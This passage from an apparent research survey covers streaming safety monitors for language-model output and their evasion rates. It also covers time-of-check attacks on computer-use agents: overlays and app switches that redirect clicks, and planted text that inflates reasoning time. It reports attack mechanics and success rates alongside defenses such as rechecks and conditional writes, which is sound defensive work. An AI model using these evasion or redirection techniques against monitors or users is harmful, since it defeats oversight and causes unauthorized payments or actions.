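The reduction in successful attacks came from the further training, but why the training helped is less clear than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues compute one gradient from tokens labelled safe or unsafe and another from examples of the verifier's reasoning. They keep only the part of the second gradient that lies along the first and add it to the first. If g is the first gradient and c · g is the part they keep, the sum is (1 + c) · g, which points along the same line as g. The reasoning examples therefore change only the size of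 each training step, or reverse it if c is below −1. The token labels alone might have produced most of the improvement. The test without this training leaves out both kinds of data, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The verifier runs while the language model continues to write, and Wang and colleagues report a total running time close to that of the fast monitor alone. But the total time doesn't show how much text the user receives before the verifier finishes. If the verifier needs two seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user can receive another 100 tokens of an answer that a monitor has already flagged, unless the service holds them back.

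### False alarms in ordinary use

About half of the answers in the ADTGuard test were harmful. Harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms matter more. If 10 out of 10,000 answers were harmful, a monitor that caught 97.2% of them and stopped 2.3% of the safe ones would stop about 10 harmful answers and 230 safe ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because test collections contain many sensitive questions and most users ask about other things.

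*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that checks the user's input and scores the answer as the model writes it. On Anthropic's own traffic, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the system's successor, also on Anthropic's traffic.

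The successor screens all traffic with a first stage that needs little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more, much as the small image classifier in the GateDrain tests passed on difficult pictures. Like Kelp, it also uses the language model's internal values. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it needs a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that checks every exchange in full. That classifier is not the 2025 system, so dividing that system's 23.7% by 40 does not give the successor's figure.

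These refusal rates are far below the false-alarm rates in the table, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow range of content, such as help with chemical weapons, whereas SentGuard covers eight categories of harm. Anthropic also tested its own product, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful answers got through.

### Showing text at once or holding it back

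A service can delete text from the screen after an alarm, but the user may already have read or copied it. To act on later evidence before the user sees the earlier words, the service must hold text back. How much this delay matters depends on who receives the text. A person reads about four words a second, and the model in the ADTGuard test wrote about 40. If the service always holds back the latest 100 tokens, or about 75 words, the user waits about two seconds at the start and then still receives text faster than they can read it.

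The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within their first tenth, or about 42 words for an average answer. With a 75-word buffer, the user would see none of a typical answer caught this early. The buffer would also give a slower check, such as FreoStream's verifier, two seconds to overrule a false alarm before the user notices an interruption.

For short answers, the buffer works like a check on the finished text, because the service shows nothing until the model has finished. In a spoken conversation, two seconds of silence before each reply would be a nuisance. A program that uses the output directly doesn't have a human reader's delay, so it may act on the text before the check stops the answer.

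A longer buffer also can't help when the harm depends on text the service released much earlier. An answer may give several harmless-looking pieces of information over many paragraphs and only connect them at the end. By then the monitor can withhold only the connection. An operator who wants to rule this out has to hold back the whole answer until the monitor has checked it, at least for the most dangerous subjects, and accept a wait of 20 seconds or more for long answers.

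The service also needs a fallback for when an alarm goes off. Li, Sheng and colleagues mention refusing, writing the answer again or switching to another model. A second attempt is easy while the flagged text is still in the buffer. If the user has already read half of the answer, the new version has to continue from that half or visibly replace it.

Attackers can evade all of these monitors. Even with both improvements, FreoStream let through 12.5% of the attacks on GPT-4o, and those attacks were not designed against it. An attacker who adapted to FreoStream would probably succeed more often.

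## Software agents that act on an out-of-date view

An agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer, for example by clicking, making a payment or deleting a file. It sends the model a screenshot or the contents of a page or file, waits for the model to choose the next step, carries out that step and starts again. Most agents receive no new information while the model reasons, so they miss whatever changes in the meantime. A person also needs time to decide, but keeps watching the screen until the click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.5 s and reached 13.2 s.

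Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The classic example is a program with administrator rights that prints files for ordinary users. It checks that the user may read report.txt, then opens report.txt. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the program prints the passwords. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a filename can come to refer to a different file. A safer program opens the file first and then checks the file it has opened, because changing what the name refers to no longer affects which file the program has open.

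A purchase can also go wrong if the page changes after the agent reads it. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. The button has not moved, so the click works and the user pays $100 over the limit. An attacker could also leave the price alone and change where the form sends the payment.

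### How many tasks are exposed

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examines where agents could act on out-of-date data in AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. Lilienthal and Hong kept the 66 tasks that need at least two steps and judged by hand whether a later step relies on something an earlier step has read. For example, an agent that reads a bill and then pays it assumes that nobody has edited the bill in between. They found that this kind of fault could occur in 56 of the 66 tasks. They did not observe it occurring, since nobody changed the data while the agents worked.

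They tested three remedies with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's instructions to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of risky plans fell only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the tasks were so explicit that they left little choice of plan.
- **Monitoring the steps.** GPT-4o marked risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and a monitor stopped the agent before it completed such a pair. It caught 25% of the risky cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
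- **Fusing tools.** The system combined two risky steps into one tool, so that the model did not reason between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the time between the steps from 1.70 to 0.07 s.

Fusing had by far the largest effect, but it works only if the agent can specify the second step before it knows the result of the first. An agent can do this for "pay the bill if it is under $600" but not for "read the reviews and book the best hotel."

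With all three remedies, the share of completed runs that contained a fault fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 risky plans out of 66. It may count only the faults that the monitor noticed, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, many more runs contained a fault, both with and without the remedies. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on the problem.

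### Pages that change before the click

An agent can fail in this way without an attacker. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built small tasks on a screen that keeps changing, such as clicking a notification before it disappears. The agent received the changing pictures on the same schedule in two conditions, but its chance to respond could expire only in the second. One agent's success rate fell from 96% in the first condition to 29% in the second, so the changing pictures alone cannot explain the drop.

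A faster model is only one possible remedy. In another task, the agent had to click a moving balloon, and at higher speeds it always missed. Chen and Wang let the model take just as long but moved the pending click to the balloon's latest observed position before sending it, which raised success from 0% to 100%. This worked because the decision to click the balloon was still right and only the position was out of date. A tracker can correct a late box in a similar way, by moving it along the object's path. In a different task, a trading signal reverses, so the action itself becomes wrong and the agent has to decide again.

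Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on websites designed to change, using nine tasks on constructed pages and five on real websites. Seven agents failed every task. The other three failed nine of the 14 but resisted all five layout changes, such as a subscription pop-up that covers the intended link. These three select a named element of the page, whereas most of the others click at a screen position. If the named element disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting by name gave no protection when a price changed or a login code expired, because the element was still the right one.

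The real websites included rotating advertisements on eBay and Amazon and live prices on Yahoo Finance, so ordinary pages can cause the fault. Some of these failures were mild, though, such as reporting a share price that was a few seconds old.

Xu tested an attack in which the attacker already runs a program on the user's computer and changes the screen one second after the agent takes a screenshot. The table shows how often the agent clicked where the attacker wanted.

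| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false warning fills the screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-plus's result was 0% because Xu had placed the window where Claude clicks, and Qwen3.6-plus clicked just below its edge. The result doesn't show that the model detected the window, and an attacker could succeed by moving it. With the invisible layer, the agent pressed what looked like the order button and the form went to the attacker's address. Xu used a test shop on the same machine, so no money moved. Someone who can run programs on a person's computer can do a lot of damage without an agent.

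An attacker on a phone needs much less access. In another paper called *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) modified an ordinary Android app that had no permission to send messages, delete files or install software. When an agent was about to press a harmless button in this app, the app brought a different app to the front, with a sensitive button in the same place. The agents took between 4.2 and 15.4 s to act, which left ample time for the switch. Redirecting a single click worked every time on all six agents tested, and one click was enough to send a text message or install an app.

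Some actions also require a confirmation. The agents confirmed a deletion in one of 60 trials when the earlier screen had nothing to do with deleting files, and in 34 of 60 when it had asked them to clear cached files. The paper's introduction gives the second rate as 100%, but only one of the six agents confirmed every time. A confirmation dialog is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent that made the mistake also answers it. These tests show unauthorized actions on a real phone, but the researchers controlled the tests and chose the apps.

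### Making the gap longer

The attacks above exploit the time that agents normally take. An attacker may also be able to make an agent take longer, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the text they read affects how many steps they write. This would be a latency attack, like using false boxes to slow down a car's tracker.

*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack on applications that give a reasoning model text from untrusted sources. The attacker adds unrelated problems to that text, and the model works through them before answering the user. The final answer stays the same, so the user has little reason to suspect manipulation. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times on one set of questions, up to 12 times on another, and up to 12.7 times for coding agents.

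*ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested ten models, three of them commercial, on prompts designed to cause long reasoning. The models used an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens on these prompts, compared with 1,222 and 4,276 on two sets of ordinary questions.

Both papers count tokens, and the time needed to generate them depends on the service. At 50 tokens a second, 1,222 tokens take 24 s and 19,263 take almost six and a half minutes. The longer delay gives a ticket price far more time to change, and an attacker would no longer need to time the change carefully. But the experiments measured only the extra reasoning, which raises costs and implies longer waits. They did not test whether the longer gap causes wrong purchases.

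### Limits on reasoning

A hard limit on reasoning tokens caps the delay regardless of what the text contains. At 50 tokens a second, a limit of 5,000 tokens stops the reasoning after 100 s. That limit is enough for the average question in both ordinary sets, but problems from a mathematics competition took 12,338 tokens on average in the ReasoningBomb tests, so it would cut off many legitimate tasks of that difficulty. A limit of 20,000 would let more of them finish, but it would also let the average attack finish. The attack used only 1.6 times as many tokens as the mathematics problems, so no single limit separates the two well.

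The limit also has to apply to the reasoning, because a limit on the length of the visible answer does nothing against an attack that leaves the answer unchanged.

Softer controls interrupt fewer legitimate tasks but give a weaker guarantee. An operator can set the token limit by task, allowing a few hundred tokens for pressing a button and many thousands for repairing a program. The agent can also treat the limit as a checkpoint, rereading the page and asking the user whether to continue. A hard task can then go on, but the delay depends on how soon the user replies.

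*OverThink* found filtering, paraphrasing and other common defences largely ineffective against planted text, so filtering is unlikely to remove the need for limits. Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks notes that a monitor that checks only whether answers are still correct may miss such an attack, so it should also track running time or repetition.

### Checking again just before acting

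An agent can also check immediately before it acts whether anything has changed. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to a page's structure, text and layout while the model reasons. If the monitor has recorded any relevant change, the agent cancels the action and alerts the user. In one of the agents that had failed all 14 tasks, this prevented every fault and added less than 0.05 s per step. A sentence in the prompt warning the model about page changes had no measurable effect.

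A gap of about 0.13 s remained between the check and the click. If the model's decision time is spread evenly between 10 and 15 s, an attacker who changes the page at a well-chosen moment would hit this gap 2.6% of the time (0.13 divided by 5). In 1,000 real attempts, changes at a fixed time succeeded twice and changes at a random time succeeded three times. The risk to one user is small, but a hostile page that receives 100,000 visits from agents could cause 200 wrong clicks.

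This check doesn't need the website's cooperation, but it can only detect changes that reach the browser. If the airline has raised the price on its server and the page still shows $500, the monitor misses the change. Xu's version, which compares screenshots and lists of open windows, has a similar limitation. It stopped all 180 attacks in the main test that visibly changed the screen, but only one of 45 that used the invisible layer, and that one was stopped because of unrelated flicker.

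False alarms may be a bigger problem in everyday use. Xu's check cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the area around the click change noticeably. On a full HD screen, that is a patch of about 64 by 64 pixels, smaller than most animated advertisements. The check raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but one that wrongly stopped one action in ten would still have about a 4% chance of the same result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can trigger their monitor too.

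If an agent cancels an action whenever the page has changed, longer reasoning leads to more cancellations. Suppose something on a page changes once a minute on average, at random moments. An agent that reasons for 24 s will find the page unchanged about two thirds of the time. If an attack stretches the reasoning to 385 s, the chance falls to 0.2%, and the agent will cancel nearly every action. The check still prevents wrong purchases, but an attacker can use it to block correct ones by prolonging the reasoning.

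An agent can lose less time if it reacts to a change at once. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) adds a fast program that examines every frame and can interrupt the model's reasoning or cancel its action. Asking the language model to repeat the check would be slower, since Xu estimates that this takes about 5 s, during which the page can change again.

### Joining the check to the action

When an agent checks data and writes in separate steps, the data can change in between, however late the check. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, forced such a change on a database and found unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

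An agent can avoid acting on out-of-date data by using a conditional write, which sends the action together with a condition. The database checks the condition and carries out the action only if it holds, allowing no other change between the check and the action. For example, an agent buying a plane ticket could send the request "sell me this ticket if the price is at most $600".

A condition that blocks an action whenever a record's version number has changed will block safe actions as well as unsafe ones. Suppose an agent wants to release a copy of some data that has passed validation. The version number goes up if someone adds an audit note to the data's record, but the release is still safe. It also goes up if the validation is later found to have failed, which makes the release unsafe. Zheng and colleagues compared three conditions, none of which allowed an unsafe write in the main test.

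| The database writes only if | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The third condition took 0.19 ms, which is negligible compared with the time the model spends reasoning. But it protects only against dangers that its designer has listed. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers outside the list, and the database let all five through. The software around the model, rather than the model, should also record the version number. When models had to copy the number into their requests, some wrote a different one, and unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of cases.

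An agent's permission to act can go out of date, just as a price can. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests a second permission check, made at the moment an action takes effect. In the tests, this check stopped every unauthorized action, including one for which the user had withdrawn approval after the first check, and blocked no authorized actions.

A conditional write works only if the service accepts the condition and enforces it. Browser makers could also help. Jiang and colleagues propose a command that clicks only if the target still matches a description, or that briefly freezes part of the page. Either version would close the 0.13 s gap, but the airline could still change the price on its server.

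### Locks, reservations and undoing

A lock prevents others from changing a record while the agent uses it. This works well for a write that takes a fraction of a millisecond, but poorly for a model that takes ten seconds to produce a decision. If each agent locked a flight's price for that long, the airline could serve only six agents a minute for that flight, and an attacker who prolonged the reasoning could block everyone else for several minutes.

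A reservation with a time limit is more practical. The airline holds one seat at $500 for ten minutes, and the agent can reason for most of that time without risking a higher price. If the agent takes longer, the reservation expires and it has to start again. The airline has to offer such reservations and accept that some of the seats it holds will remain unsold. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) points out that these time limits depend on assumptions about clocks, and that a database's protections do not cover facts held by remote services. A purchase that depends on an airline's price and a bank's exchange rate may therefore need a guarantee from each.

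Making actions reversible helps when prevention fails. An agent can move a file to the trash instead of deleting it, or save a message as a draft, on its own. Cancelling a purchase depends on the seller, and an agent cannot undo a message the recipient has already read. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model could compare the result of each step with the user's goal, but this requires another slow model call, and the model's judgment may vary between runs.

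Any remedy that relies on the website fails if the website is the attacker, because a shop that raises its price on purpose will not honor a condition against doing so. The user's bank could still enforce such a condition, for example by approving a payment only if it goes to the named airline and is no more than $600. The bank would check this at the moment of payment, however long the agent took to decide.
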